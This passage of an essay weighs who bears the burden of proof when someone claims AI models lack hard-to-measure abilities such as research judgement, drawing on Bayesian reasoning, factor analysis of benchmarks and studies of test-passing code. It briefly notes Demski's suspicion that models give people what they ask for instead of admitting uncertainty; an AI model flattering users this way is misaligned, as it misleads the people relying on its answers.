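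Demski then relied on changes in how developers train models. A model that only imitates human text can at best match what people write. If developers also reward it for answers that people rate highly, its answers could in principle improve up to the limit of people's ability to judge them. Since 2024, developers have also rewarded models for solving problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as programming tasks with tests. He thought this last method could improve models up to the limit of what people can test, which includes performance far above the human level.

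TsviBT's selection argument is that models have become good at tasks that are short, have a clear score and come with many examples of good performance because developers optimized them for these tasks, which are the easiest to train on. But some of the best signs of understanding come from work that takes a long time, has no clear score and leaves few examples to learn from. People are less likely to notice when a model does badly at this work, because it is harder to talk about.

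In the dialogue, TsviBT compared AI training with evolution. A small genetic change might affect how a brain develops over twenty years, and evolution will favour it if the resulting adult leaves more descendants, whether it improves mental operations that take half a second or five years. A model in training, by contrast, gets its feedback mostly from single, short tasks. Developers also test their ideas in small training runs before paying for a large one, so they mainly correct problems that show up in small runs. TsviBT therefore expected AI systems to have an odd mixture of strengths and weaknesses compared with evolved minds, and Demski said he agreed with all of this.

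Benchmarks, like training, need tasks that are short and easy to score, so both are most likely to miss the same abilities. A model with many excellent scores could have every other ability or lack many of them, and its scores would look much the same.

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from much the same observation but is far more optimistic. His "verifier's law" (2025) holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is highly verifiable if it meets five conditions:

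- everyone agrees on what a good solution is;
- checking a solution takes a few seconds;
- it is possible to check many solutions at once;
- the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution;
- it is easy to rank solutions from better to worse, instead of only marking them right or wrong.

Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, and that it will have a "jagged edge", with much greater ability at verifiable tasks than at others. A diet of bison and broccoli is easy to propose but hard to verify, because it would take years to find out whether it benefits most people. Research judgement is also hard to verify, because its results take years to appear, experts disagree about them, and a good choice of question can fail through bad luck.

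The word "proportional" makes the law sound more exact than it is, since Wei gives no way to measure either quantity. His main evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks. But Wei himself says that a benchmark that didn't meet those conditions would be unlikely to become popular. The record therefore shows that AI does well on verifiable tasks, but provides very little evidence about how it does on the rest.

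If TsviBT and Wei are even roughly right, the fact that an ability is hard to measure is some evidence that models lack it. In an invented example, running a laboratory takes forty abilities, twenty easy to measure and twenty hard, and a model has eighteen of the easy ones and twelve of the hard ones. It lacks ten of the forty, or 25%. If the colleague learns only that a particular ability is hard to measure, he should raise his estimate that the model lacks it from 25% to 40%. But the argument may not be enough, because the model in this example still probably has the ability.

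The selection argument also can't show which of the hard abilities are missing. It would support a complaint about the model's taste in jokes as much as one about its research judgement. So the researcher still needs her own evidence, such as projects in which the model chose dead ends.

The more skills carry over from the tasks that developers train on, the weaker the argument is. Demski notes that models trained on checkable problems also improve at many other tasks. If the improvement carried over completely, a hard-to-measure ability would be no more likely to be missing than any other. Measurement can also improve. Wei points out that people can make a task much easier to verify by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance. Once someone finds a good way to measure an ability, developers can train for it, and the gap may soon close.

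This offers another explanation for a habit that makes critics of AI look bad. They name a gap, a model closes it, and they name another that nobody has measured. Flew would suspect that the original claim is losing its content. But if developers quickly close any gap they can measure, the same pattern would appear whether the critics were right every time or wrong every time. To tell which, one has to check whether the models lacked each ability when the critics said they did.

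### Courts judge intent without a definition

Demski asked whether someone could build a benchmark of analogies to test TsviBT's claim that models don't pick up new analogies as people do. TsviBT answered that a request for concrete predictions is "kind of an annoying and bad question" when people use it to avoid thinking about a claim that is still rough. He then repeated both the three criteria he had given Greenblatt and his comparison with judgements of criminal intent.

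TsviBT is right that a claim can deserve belief before anyone has operationalized it. A jury, for example, has no scoring rule for deciding whether a man meant to kill. It may hear that he bought the knife that morning and lied about where he was going, and then ask what somebody who did those things was probably trying to do. Two people who bet on his intent could know all these facts and still disagree about who had won. Yet hardly anyone thinks that claims about intent are therefore meaningless, or that courts should wait until psychologists have developed a test for intent.

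Courts do demand evidence, though, and a high standard of proof before they convict. By this comparison, the researcher doesn't have to define judgement, but she can't just say "you can tell". She would have to describe what the model did and let her colleague offer another explanation.

Jurors can infer a defendant's intent because they know a great deal about how people behave, but TsviBT argues that such knowledge is unreliable when applied to models. The researcher relies on it too when she sees the model choose a dead end and thinks that nobody with good judgement would have done that. Demski suspected that language models produce bad proofs partly because their training taught them to give people what they ask for instead of admitting uncertainty. A model might likewise recommend a poor project because the prompt seemed to favour it. So if a model's successes are weaker evidence of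 its ability than a person's would be, its failures may be weaker evidence too.

TsviBT also said how he hoped to convey his meaning without a definition. When he talked about analogies, he was hinting at episodes of hard, creative thinking that he remembered or had watched in others, such as children dealing with unfamiliar problems. He wanted Demski to recall similar episodes, ask what had produced the thinking, and consider whether a given computer program was likely to do the same. This is a reasonable way to begin explaining an unclear idea, but it is much weaker as evidence, because two people can reach opposite conclusions from their own memories and have no way to find out who is right.

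### Whether the gap matters

In some replies, Demski denied that there is much of a gap. He said models are already slightly original, and he gave reasons to think their other weaknesses are not fundamental. One weakness is that language models need far more training data than people do. Demski pointed to the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a person learns from. These models had reached the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. TsviBT asked what this proved, since GPT-2 was much worse than the models under discussion. Demski answered that the teams had small budgets, and that even this result should have been impossible if transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) could not learn efficiently.

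Demski also had a reply that accepts the gap but denies that it will last. He was answering a comparison by Mateusz Bagiński, who had attended a live debate between the two. People who worry about AI safety often say that developers may fix every danger anyone names and still be killed by one that nobody thought of. Bagiński suggested that Demski, similarly, could propose a remedy for each known weakness of language models but should expect others that nobody had yet described. Demski answered that the cases differ because a single safety failure might be fatal, while a developer whose model falls short can try again.

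Bagiński later pointed out that Demski's claim was about 2030, and that endless retrying would be relevant only to whether developers succeed eventually. He also thought that many of the weaknesses might share a cause that fixing them one at a time would not remove. TsviBT similarly said that developers could keep producing systems that do more and more tasks without those systems becoming much more creative.

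Demski also replied that the gap might persist but wouldn't matter much. Developers concentrate on programming and long independent tasks because they need these to automate their own research. Demski thinks AI research has lacked people to carry out ideas more than it has lacked ideas. A professor's plan might take several generations of doctoral students thirty years to implement. If AI systems could do that work in a few weeks, people could quickly try every promising idea, and would supply the originality themselves. TsviBT agreed that this would speed up research, but thought it was unlikely to more than double the speed of progress towards AGI. Most researchers never have the kind of idea he had in mind, and he didn't think ten times as much free time would produce ten times as many such ideas.

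Demski was less sure by the end that he could do without originality. He wrote that, depending on how one defines the word, a wave of innovation driven by AI "isn't coming if current AIs are zero creative". He had also lowered his estimated probability of an intelligence explosion before 2030 from 50% to about 30%. TsviBT said he still couldn't see how anyone would arrive at 30%.

These replies have different consequences for the burden of proof. If the colleague says that the model has some judgement and is gaining more, he and the researcher still disagree about the gap, and each can ask the other for evidence. If he says that its judgement doesn't matter because her students will choose the questions, he is no longer disputing her claim, so he can't ask her to name a test for it. He must now show that the laboratory would do well under that arrangement.

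### Limits in principle

TsviBT thinks machines could clearly have general intelligence, because evolution produced it, and in 2023 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by about 2075. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make the much stronger claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence.

Their argument depends on a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over a long stretch of one history equals the average over many parallel histories. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins one round and loses the next is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original amount, a loss of about 5% a round. Almost every player eventually loses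 nearly everything, even though the average keeps rising.

Machine learning normally assumes that training data and the data a model later receives come from the same fixed distribution. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human intelligence and its environment are non-ergodic, so the future will always differ from any sample of the past. If so, a model that makes few errors on past data may still do poorly on new data. They conclude that nobody can build a mathematical model that reproduces intelligent behaviour, and that computers can therefore never show it.

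The conclusion doesn't follow, because a system can do well without a guarantee. People learn from the past too, and Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation. They also say that the brain is entirely physical, so they need to explain why no artificial system could do the same. They answer that simulating a brain would require the equations and starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> particles, which nobody could obtain. That may well rule out copying a brain particle by particle. But evolution made brains without a mathematical model, and developers may not need to copy a brain.

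Landgrebe and Smith are more cautious about benchmarks. They argue that flaws in the tests weaken the case that models have general intelligence, but accept that the flaws don't show that models lack it. They also accept that models continue to make measurable progress on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data. This progress is hard to reconcile with their prediction that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of text absent from their training material, since almost any long, newly written sentence is such a sequence. They may mean text that is more radically new, but then they need to say how different it must be.

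TsviBT can defend his position by showing that the evidence for general ability is weak. That isn't enough for Landgrebe and Smith, who assert that something is impossible and so bear the burden of persuasion. The researcher has no reason to take on that burden, since her complaint is only about one model.

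## The view that the burden depends on probabilities and costs

Perhaps neither the researcher nor her colleague has a standing duty to prove anything. Each can start with some probability that the model lacks research judgement and revise it as evidence comes in. If they also have to make a decision, such as whether the model should choose the laboratory's projects, how much proof they need depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The burden can then fall on different people in different situations, even when everyone agrees about the evidence.

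### When a lack of proof is evidence

The colleague may say that people have tried for years to show that models lack judgement and nobody has succeeded. This is an argument from ignorance, which treats the lack of proof for one side as a reason to believe the other, and textbooks have long listed it as a fallacy. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares the usual example, that ghosts exist because nobody has proven that they don't, with the argument that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects. The second argument also relies on a lack of evidence, but it can be a good one.

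The difference is how well people can search. Proper trials would probably show if a drug was toxic, but nobody has a reliable way to detect ghosts, and most people think them very unlikely to begin with. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, had already concluded that the textbook examples are weak arguments rather than unsound ones.

Hahn and colleagues calculate the strength of such an argument with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Applied to gaps instead of toxic drugs, it works as follows. Let *h* be the probability of a gap before anyone looks for it. Let *n* be the test's sensitivity, the probability that it shows a gap if there is one, and *l* its selectivity, the probability that it shows none if there is none. After one test that shows nothing, the probability of a gap is

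(1 − *n*)*h* / [(1 − *n*)*h* + *l*(1 − *h*)]

If *n* equals 1 − *l*, the test shows a gap equally often whether or not one exists, and the result leaves *h* unchanged.

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) uses the same theorem to argue against the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. A lack of bear tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, as long as somebody looked and a bear would have made tracks more likely. It stops being evidence if a friend at the cabin always covers up the tracks. Developers can have the same effect when they train a model on the kind of question a test contains, because the model may then pass without the ability the test was meant to detect.

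The philosopher Douglas Walton gave the example of a railway timetable. If it doesn't list Hatfield as a stop for the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle, passengers can conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because a timetable lists every stop. Hahn and colleagues point out that completeness comes in degrees. Suppose Smith hasn't told the organizer of a staff picnic that he isn't coming. That is a good reason to expect him if everyone else has replied, but almost no reason if nobody has. Benchmarks cover some abilities thoroughly and research judgement hardly at all, so the colleague can't rely on them to be complete, as passengers can with a timetable.

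Ordinary readers seem to notice the difference. Hahn and colleagues asked 72 undergraduates to rate, from 0 to 10, arguments based on what various records did or didn't mention. Arguments of the same form as the ghost example averaged 3.36, but 6.16 when they concerned a library catalogue and whether a book was on the shelf. These ratings show only what people find convincing, but they fit poorly with the idea that such arguments are bad because of their form.

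### Ten attempts that find nothing

Stephens acknowledges that his analysis doesn't establish how much a missing observation should count. An invented case shows how widely that can vary.

Suppose the researcher and her colleague start at even odds that the gap is real. Ten people independently try to demonstrate it, each by building a task on which the model does clearly worse than competent people, and all ten fail. Each attempt had a 0.30 chance of success if the gap is real, and a 0.05 chance of seeming to succeed if it isn't, for instance because of a bad prompt.

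A likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. For one failed attempt, the ratio is 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. The ratios of independent attempts multiply, so for all ten it is (0.70/0.95)<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.047. Even odds therefore become odds of about 21 to 1 against a gap, and its probability falls to

0.70<sup>10</sup> / (0.70<sup>10</sup> + 0.95<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 0.028 / 0.627 ≈ 4.5%

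If research judgement is so hard to test that each attempt has only a 0.08 chance of exposing a real gap, the same calculation, with 0.92 in place of 0.70, gives about 42%. The two of them learn about as much from ten attempts of this kind as from a single attempt of the first kind, which would also have lowered the probability to 42%. Lowering it to 4.5% would take about 95 attempts of this kind. The absence of a test that shows the gap is evidence against the gap only to the extent that people's attempts would have exposed it if it were real.

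A researcher who says that an ability is hard to test usually makes a successful demonstration weaker evidence for her claim. One success would raise the probability of a gap from 50% to 86% with the first set of figures, but only to 62% with the second, because the chance of success if there is a gap (0.08) is not much higher than the chance if there isn't (0.05). She needs a demonstration that hardly ever happens by accident. If a model with good judgement had only a 0.001 chance of failing her task, a single success would raise the probability of a gap from 50% to almost 99%, even though ten failed attempts would lower it only to about 30%.

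This multiplication assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the gap was real, the result of one attempt would not help us predict the others. Ten people who give the model versions of the same puzzle may in effect have made one attempt, and the probability would then fall only to 42%.

A shared blind spot is more likely. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that all ten tasks are too short for judgement to matter, so that each has only a 0.05 chance of seeming to reveal the gap even if it is real. With the first set of figures, the probability of a gap then falls to 19% instead of 4.5%. No number of additional short tasks could bring it below about 17%, but one good attempt with a long task could. TsviBT's selection argument is a reason to take this possibility seriously, since it implies that people mostly build tests for what is easy to test.

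### What a mistake would cost

A probability of 42% or 4.5% is enough for someone who only wants to know what to believe. People need a standard of proof when they have to act as though the ability were present or absent.

Suppose a safety officer must decide whether to treat a model as lacking a dangerous ability. If he does so and the model has the ability, the resulting harm costs 100. If he treats the ability as present and it is absent, his unnecessary precautions cost 5. Let *p* be the probability that the ability is present. Treating it as absent has an expected cost of 100*p*, and treating it as present has an expected cost of 5(1 − *p*). He should therefore treat it as absent only if

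100*p* < 5(1 − *p*), which means *p* < 5/105, or about 4.8%.

The line is at 50% when the two mistakes are equally bad, as they are for a forecaster who has to answer yes or no and loses the same amount for either error.

If the officer and the forecaster both start at even odds and see one attempt of the first kind expose a gap, both put the probability that the ability is present at 14%. The forecaster can say that the ability is absent. The officer can't treat it as absent, because 14% is above his threshold of 4.8%. If a second independent attempt also exposed a gap, the probability would fall to 2.7%, which would be enough for him. They may rightly demand different proof of the same claim without disagreeing about the evidence, and the officer would be wrong to report a higher probability merely because the stakes were high. A developer such as Anthropic is in the officer's position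 when it has to show that its own model lacks a dangerous ability.

Legal rules can take the same form. Kaplow (2013), in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules*, shows that various legal criteria amount to likelihood ratio tests, in which a court imposes liability or some other outcome only if the strength of the evidence exceeds a threshold. The officer needs odds of more than 20 to 1 that the ability is absent. He therefore needs evidence with a likelihood ratio above 20 if he starts at even odds, or above 5 if he starts at 4 to 1 in favour of absence. William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

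Costs can favour the researcher too. If she lets the model choose her projects and it has no judgement, she may waste five years of funding. If she refuses and it would have chosen well, she has only done some unnecessary work. If these mistakes have costs of 100 and 5, she should keep choosing the projects herself unless the probability that the model has judgement is above about 95%. She can therefore turn down her colleague's proposal without showing that the model lacks judgement.

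*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (Macagno and Walton, 2010) discusses a similar case described by the American jurist John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, B is against it, and M will invest only if he learns that it would be profitable. A bears what Wigmore called the "risk of nonpersuasion", because B gets his way if M stays in doubt. Costs can explain M's condition, since a bad investment could lose him his money, while staying out loses him only a possible profit.

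Costs may also explain some arguments that seem to have little to do with evidence. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* objects that some arguments from ignorance are cogent even where a claim could be true without anyone knowing it. An inspector who closes a bridge because nobody has shown that it is safe may be making such an argument. He needn't think that the bridge will probably fall, or that earlier inspections would have found a fault.

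### Guesses, starting points and rules of debate

Nobody knows whether an attempt to demonstrate a gap would succeed with probability 0.30 or 0.08, so these results can look more exact than they are. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, reply that people can use a coarse scale, such as five values from 0.1 for "very unlikely" to 0.9 for "almost certain". They can then vary their guesses to see whether the conclusion changes. The table varies the guesses for the ten failed attempts, assuming the attempts are independent and the chance of a false alarm is always 0.05. Each entry is the probability that a gap exists after all ten attempts have failed.

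| Probability of a gap at the start | Each attempt has a 0.08 chance of exposing a real gap | 0.20 chance | 0.30 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 19% | 5.6% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 42% | 15% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 69% | 35% | 12% |

The safety officer needs a probability above 95% to treat the ability as absent. No entry is close to that, so he doesn't have to decide which guess is right. The forecaster's verdict depends on the guesses in only one case, where the gap looked likely at the start and the tests were poor.

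People could also better estimate how well the tests detect a lack of research judgement by giving the same ten tasks to an old, weak model that everyone agrees has none. If it failed only a few, a newer model's success would mean little. If it failed most of them, the result would be harder to interpret, since an old model may fail only because it can't follow the instructions.

Walton had a deeper doubt about using probabilities. He imagined a small man accusing a large man of assault. The small man says he would hardly have attacked someone who could easily beat him, and the large man says he would hardly have attacked a small man in front of witnesses. Walton concluded that the charge and its denial are both plausible, which the rules of probability don't allow. Hahn and Oaksford answer that this is ordinary conflicting evidence, and that anyone who weighs it must end with a single probability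 for the charge. Someone who gave the charge a probability of 0.6 and its denial 0.5 would pay $11 for two bets, $6 on the charge and $5 on the denial, and collect only $10 whichever was true. In the same way, the researcher's list of dead ends and her colleague's list of good choices can both be impressive, but they can't make it likely both that the model has judgement and that it lacks it.

The objection that people's starting probabilities decide the dispute is harder to answer. People who start at 25% and 75% end about 11 percentage points apart with the best tests in the table, but remain 50 points apart with the worst. Hahn and Oaksford say that opinions will converge given enough suitable evidence, except for anyone who starts at exactly 0% or 100%. This does little to answer the objection when the ability is hard to test, because suitable evidence is then scarce.

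Even odds aren't a neutral starting point either. Hahn and Oaksford discuss an urn of white, red and blue balls. Someone who knows nothing else could give white a probability of 1/2, by treating the possibilities as white or coloured, or 1/3, by treating each colour as a separate possibility. The researcher faces the same problem, because judgement in her sense has two parts, choosing good questions and dropping bad ones. A model could have both, only the first, only the second, or neither. If she treats these four possibilities as equally likely, the probability that the model lacks at least one part starts at 75%.

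Hahn and Oaksford's more useful answer is that people with different starting points can still agree on a likelihood ratio, and therefore on how far a piece of evidence should move them. Their remaining disagreement is then about what to expect before testing, which they can argue about directly. TsviBT and Abram Demski did this when they discussed how many new ideas general intelligence requires. In the hardest cases, such arguments will matter more than any test result, and the probabilities can't replace them.

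Hahn and Oaksford argued in 2007 that scholars were too hasty in transferring the burden of proof from law to everyday argument. Walton's main defence of burdens, made with Macagno in reply, concerns how discussions work. Macagno and Walton distinguish a global burden, which the participants fix at the start by agreeing who must prove what and to which standard, from the local burdens that come with each claim or challenge. Unless people first agree on the issue, they can pass the burden back and forth and never finish. Macagno and Walton also separate a dispute, in which both sides have a thesis to prove, from a dissent, in which one side has a thesis and the other only doubts it. The colleague should therefore make clear whether he merely doubts that the model lacks judgement, which leaves him nothing to prove, or claims that the model has it, which he must then prove.

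According to *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof* (2002), the question of who should go first in defending a position arises only when someone answers a challenge with a challenge of their own. The researcher does this when she responds to the demand for a test by asking why exam scores are evidence of judgement. She and her colleague can't both go first, so they need a rule.

Hahn and Oaksford accept that discussions need rules of procedure even if the strength of an argument can be measured objectively, since people who silence an opponent, for example, may never hear the strongest argument. But a rule about who speaks next can't settle what anyone should believe afterwards. Hahn and colleagues make a similar point about the complaint that a believer in ghosts is "shifting the burden of proof". Whoever makes the complaint must first explain why the lack of disproof is a bad reason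 for belief in this case, and that explanation already shows what is wrong with the argument.

The colleague may reasonably ask the researcher to speak first, because she watched the model work and he didn't. If she has nothing to report, he can end the conversation. But he should lower his probability of a gap only to the extent that she would have had something to report if the gap were real.

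## What scores and failures reveal about an untested ability

The colleague might say he doesn't need a test of research judgement, because models that do well on one test usually do well on others. If that pattern is strong enough, high scores are evidence about abilities nobody has tested, and he has the justification TsviBT asked for. Researchers have studied the pattern with methods psychologists developed to study human intelligence.

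### Extracting a common factor

Suppose many models take three tests, and their scores correlate at 0.72 for mathematics and coding, 0.63 for mathematics and reading, and 0.56 for coding and reading. A correlation of 1 would mean that two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 that they are unrelated. A common factor is an unobserved quantity that would account for all three correlations, and a test's loading is its correlation with that factor. If one factor accounts for everything the tests share, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. The only positive loadings that fit are 0.9 for mathematics, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for reading. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor explains, which is 81% for mathematics.

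For more tests and factors, researchers use the equation *x* = *Lf* + *e*, where *x* is a model's list of scores, *f* is its standing on each factor, *L* is the table of loadings and *e* is the errors specific to each test. A computer searches for the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations.

If research judgement also has a loading of 0.7, and a model stands two standard deviations above average on the factor, its expected judgement is 1.4 standard deviations above average. If the quantities are normally distributed, there is only about a 2.5% chance that its judgement is below average. With a loading of 0.2, that chance is 34%. Nobody can find out which loading is right without measuring judgement in many models. So the colleague can infer little about judgement even from a factor that explains the existing tests very well, unless he has another reason to think that judgement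 resembles what the tests measure.

A high loading wouldn't be enough for him either, because correlations only show how models compare with each other. The models with the best exam scores could have the best judgement of any model and still have worse judgement than a first-year student.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Ryan Kearns, applies factor analysis to 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult multiple-choice puzzles. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. The correlation was 0.93 between two tasks that both involve recalling the attributes of listed objects, but only 0.11 between a task about sport and a logic puzzle about liars. A single factor explained 72% of the variation the tasks had in common.

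Larger models score higher on nearly everything, so this factor may reflect size rather than general intelligence. When Kearns removed the part of each score that he could predict from a model's size, the average correlation fell to 0.48. He concluded that the dominant factor is mainly a proxy for size, and that an earlier study was wrong to treat a similar one as a general ability.

His results support a weaker conclusion. When he allowed for scores levelling off near the top and bottom of a test, but not yet for size, three large factors had already replaced the dominant one. They explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation, and adding size hardly changed these figures. The remaining correlation of 0.48 also suggests that the tasks share something besides size, perhaps the quality of the training data. If whatever they share improves a model's abilities in general, a high-scoring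 model probably has better judgement too. But if it only reflects how well developers have prepared models for short puzzles, a high score is almost no evidence of how well a model could run a laboratory.

### Predicting results on new tasks

A more direct way to check the colleague's inference is to hide some results and try to predict them. Kearns predicted the scores on each of his 19 tasks using factors he had estimated from the other 18. His average squared error, on a transformed scale of scores, was 1.16, compared with 3.56 when he used only the models' size. But the errors for individual tasks ranged from 0.08 for answering questions about a table of penguins to 5.88 for reasoning about a sequence of events. His method also did slightly better than an existing way of predicting scores, though the difference was not statistically significant.

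These predictions needed some results from the hidden task. Kearns used the lower four-fifths of the scores to learn how the task depended on the factors, then predicted the top fifth. There are no scores for research judgement, so this method cannot predict it.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, avoid this difficulty by looking at what each question demands. They wrote 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and understanding other people's minds, each running from 0 to "5 and above". GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, and on a sample of them its ratings agreed well with those of five people. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, provided no other demand of the question is higher.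 For example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of natural science.

In the supplement to the *Nature* version of this work, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) contrast their scales with factor analysis, in which researchers extract factors from a whole population of models and then have to work out what the factors mean. The new scales define each ability in advance, and a model's value for an ability depends only on that model's results.

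For each of 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from a question's demands whether the model would answer correctly. They scored each program by how often it gave a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one it got wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on unfamiliar tasks, and 0.75 on unfamiliar benchmarks. On unfamiliar benchmarks, scores fell most for programs predicting reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. None of the models is newer than early 2025, so the figures may differ for current systems.

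The colleague is therefore right that results on some tasks are informative about others, but they become less so as the tasks become less alike. Even the unfamiliar benchmarks consisted of written questions whose answers someone could mark. Choosing research projects for five years differs from the training questions much more than one benchmark differs from another. The collection also had few questions that required strong verbal expression, spatial reasoning or understanding of other minds.

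The scales could also help the researcher. If a model's abilities are well above what a task demands on all 18 scales, the model should usually succeed. If it keeps failing, and neither the task's length nor mistakes in the ratings explain why, the task probably requires something that the scales leave out. She would then have evidence of a gap before anyone had built a benchmark for it.

### High scores that don't carry over

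Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, argues that benchmark results are not a reliable guide to general ability. He compares them with IQ tests, where practice raises people's scores but makes those scores less predictive of how they will do at other things. Developers can fit a model to a test much more thoroughly than any person can practise, by choosing the model's design and training data with the test in mind. On one science benchmark, GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the published physics questions but only 26% of new computer-generated ones. In another study, changing the order of multiple-choice answers changed accuracy by up to 25 percentage points.

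Such results are good evidence that many scores overstated what models could do. But they mostly concern GPT-4 and older models, and someone would have to repeat the experiments to know whether newer models have the same weaknesses. Researchers found these weaknesses by testing for them. Fodor's examples are gaps that one benchmark missed and another revealed.

Fodor's argument is less convincing when a model succeeds at something new. FrontierMath consists of original mathematics problems that its makers kept private so that models could not train on them. Fodor answers that problems may require deep insight from people but not from models. He adds that the answers are numbers, so nobody checks the reasoning. Mathematicians could fix that by asking for proofs. But his point about insight would apply to any problem a model solved, unless he also explained how a model without insight would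 solve it and where that method would fail.

He comes closer to such an explanation in a case that resembles the researcher's. Language models had beaten human experts at predicting the results of neuroscience studies from their abstracts. A follow-up study repeated the test with models trained on neuroscience articles with their characters in reverse order, and these models did at least as well. Fodor infers that the models were not using the features of an abstract that people use. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) gives this warning in general form, calling it an "ascription fallacy" to conclude that a system has the same competence as people just because it gets the same results.

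The warning is correct, but a model can have a capability without having the same competence as a scientist. If a model chose good projects by some method that no scientist uses, the laboratory would still have good projects. The method matters because it might stop working. A model that recognizes patterns in published neuroscience may predict the results of ordinary studies very well but have no basis for predicting the answer to a question unlike anything in the literature. Those may be the questions most worth asking in a laboratory.

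### Code that passes its tests

In programming, researchers can compare an automatic score with an expert's opinion of the same work. Benchmarks usually mark code by running tests on it. A software project's maintainers read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it into the project. Programmers had long complained that a model's code could pass every test and still not be good enough to use.

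METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined this complaint in *Research Update: Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025). It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the project developers' tests on 38% of the tasks. People who reviewed the code by hand found that none of it was ready to merge. It often did what the task asked, but had too few tests of its own, broke the project's formatting rules or was badly written.

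METR followed this with *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems that programmers had reported in real software. METR asked maintainers to review test-passing solutions written by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. METR did not conclude that the agents were incapable of better work, because the agents, unlike human programmers, had no chance to revise their solutions after criticism.

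Before these studies, people who said that working code was not always usable had no measurement of the gap. Now they have a figure that others can check and developers can try to improve. The complaint applies to only some of the agents' work, since maintainers would have accepted about half of their solutions. The researcher could get a similar figure for research judgement by having supervisors rate projects blind.

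Automatic marking can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which amounts to at least 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which inflates their scores.

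Answer keys can be wrong as well. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks of social understanding, moral judgement and similar subjects. On average, people agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time. In one task, the official answer was that the sentence "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 on a scale from 0 to 100 (definitely supportive). A model that read the sentence as most people do would lose the mark, and someone looking only at the score might conclude that it lacks social understanding.

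### When a failure shows a lack of ability

People accept that a student can know a subject and fail the exam because of nerves, or know nothing and pass by cheating. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, observe that researchers look for ways a language model might have succeeded without an ability, but seldom for ways it might have failed despite having it. They suspect that researchers do this to avoid treating models as human, which is a reasonable aim, but they call the difference in treatment a bias if nobody justifies it.

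Lakretz and colleagues (2022) tested people and language models on difficult sentences like "The keys that the man near the doors holds are rusty", where the verb "are" has to agree with "keys" despite the other nouns in between. People did better. Lampinen (2023) noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen the test sentences without any explanation. When he put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with more levels of nesting than the people had faced. The original comparison had therefore partly measured the effect of being told what the task was.

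Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary factor" for an obstacle that worsens performance but is separate from the ability in question. It can be hard to tell whether an obstacle is separate. Webb and colleagues (2023) found that language models matched people on puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell (2024) found that the models did much worse when the alphabet was rearranged, and took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the new puzzles required counting through the rearranged letters, which language models do badly without a tool such as a programming environment.

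This reply is fair if models solve the puzzles once they have the tool. Without that evidence, it would be an excuse like those Antony Flew's believer makes for the gardener, because almost any failure has some part that one could call auxiliary. The colleague must meet the same condition. If he says the model chose a dead end because it hadn't read the laboratory's old notebooks, he should supply the notebooks and see whether it chooses better. He couldn't use this defence if the model had the notebooks and failed to see which results mattered, since seeing that is part of research judgement.

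### What it takes to say that a model cannot do something

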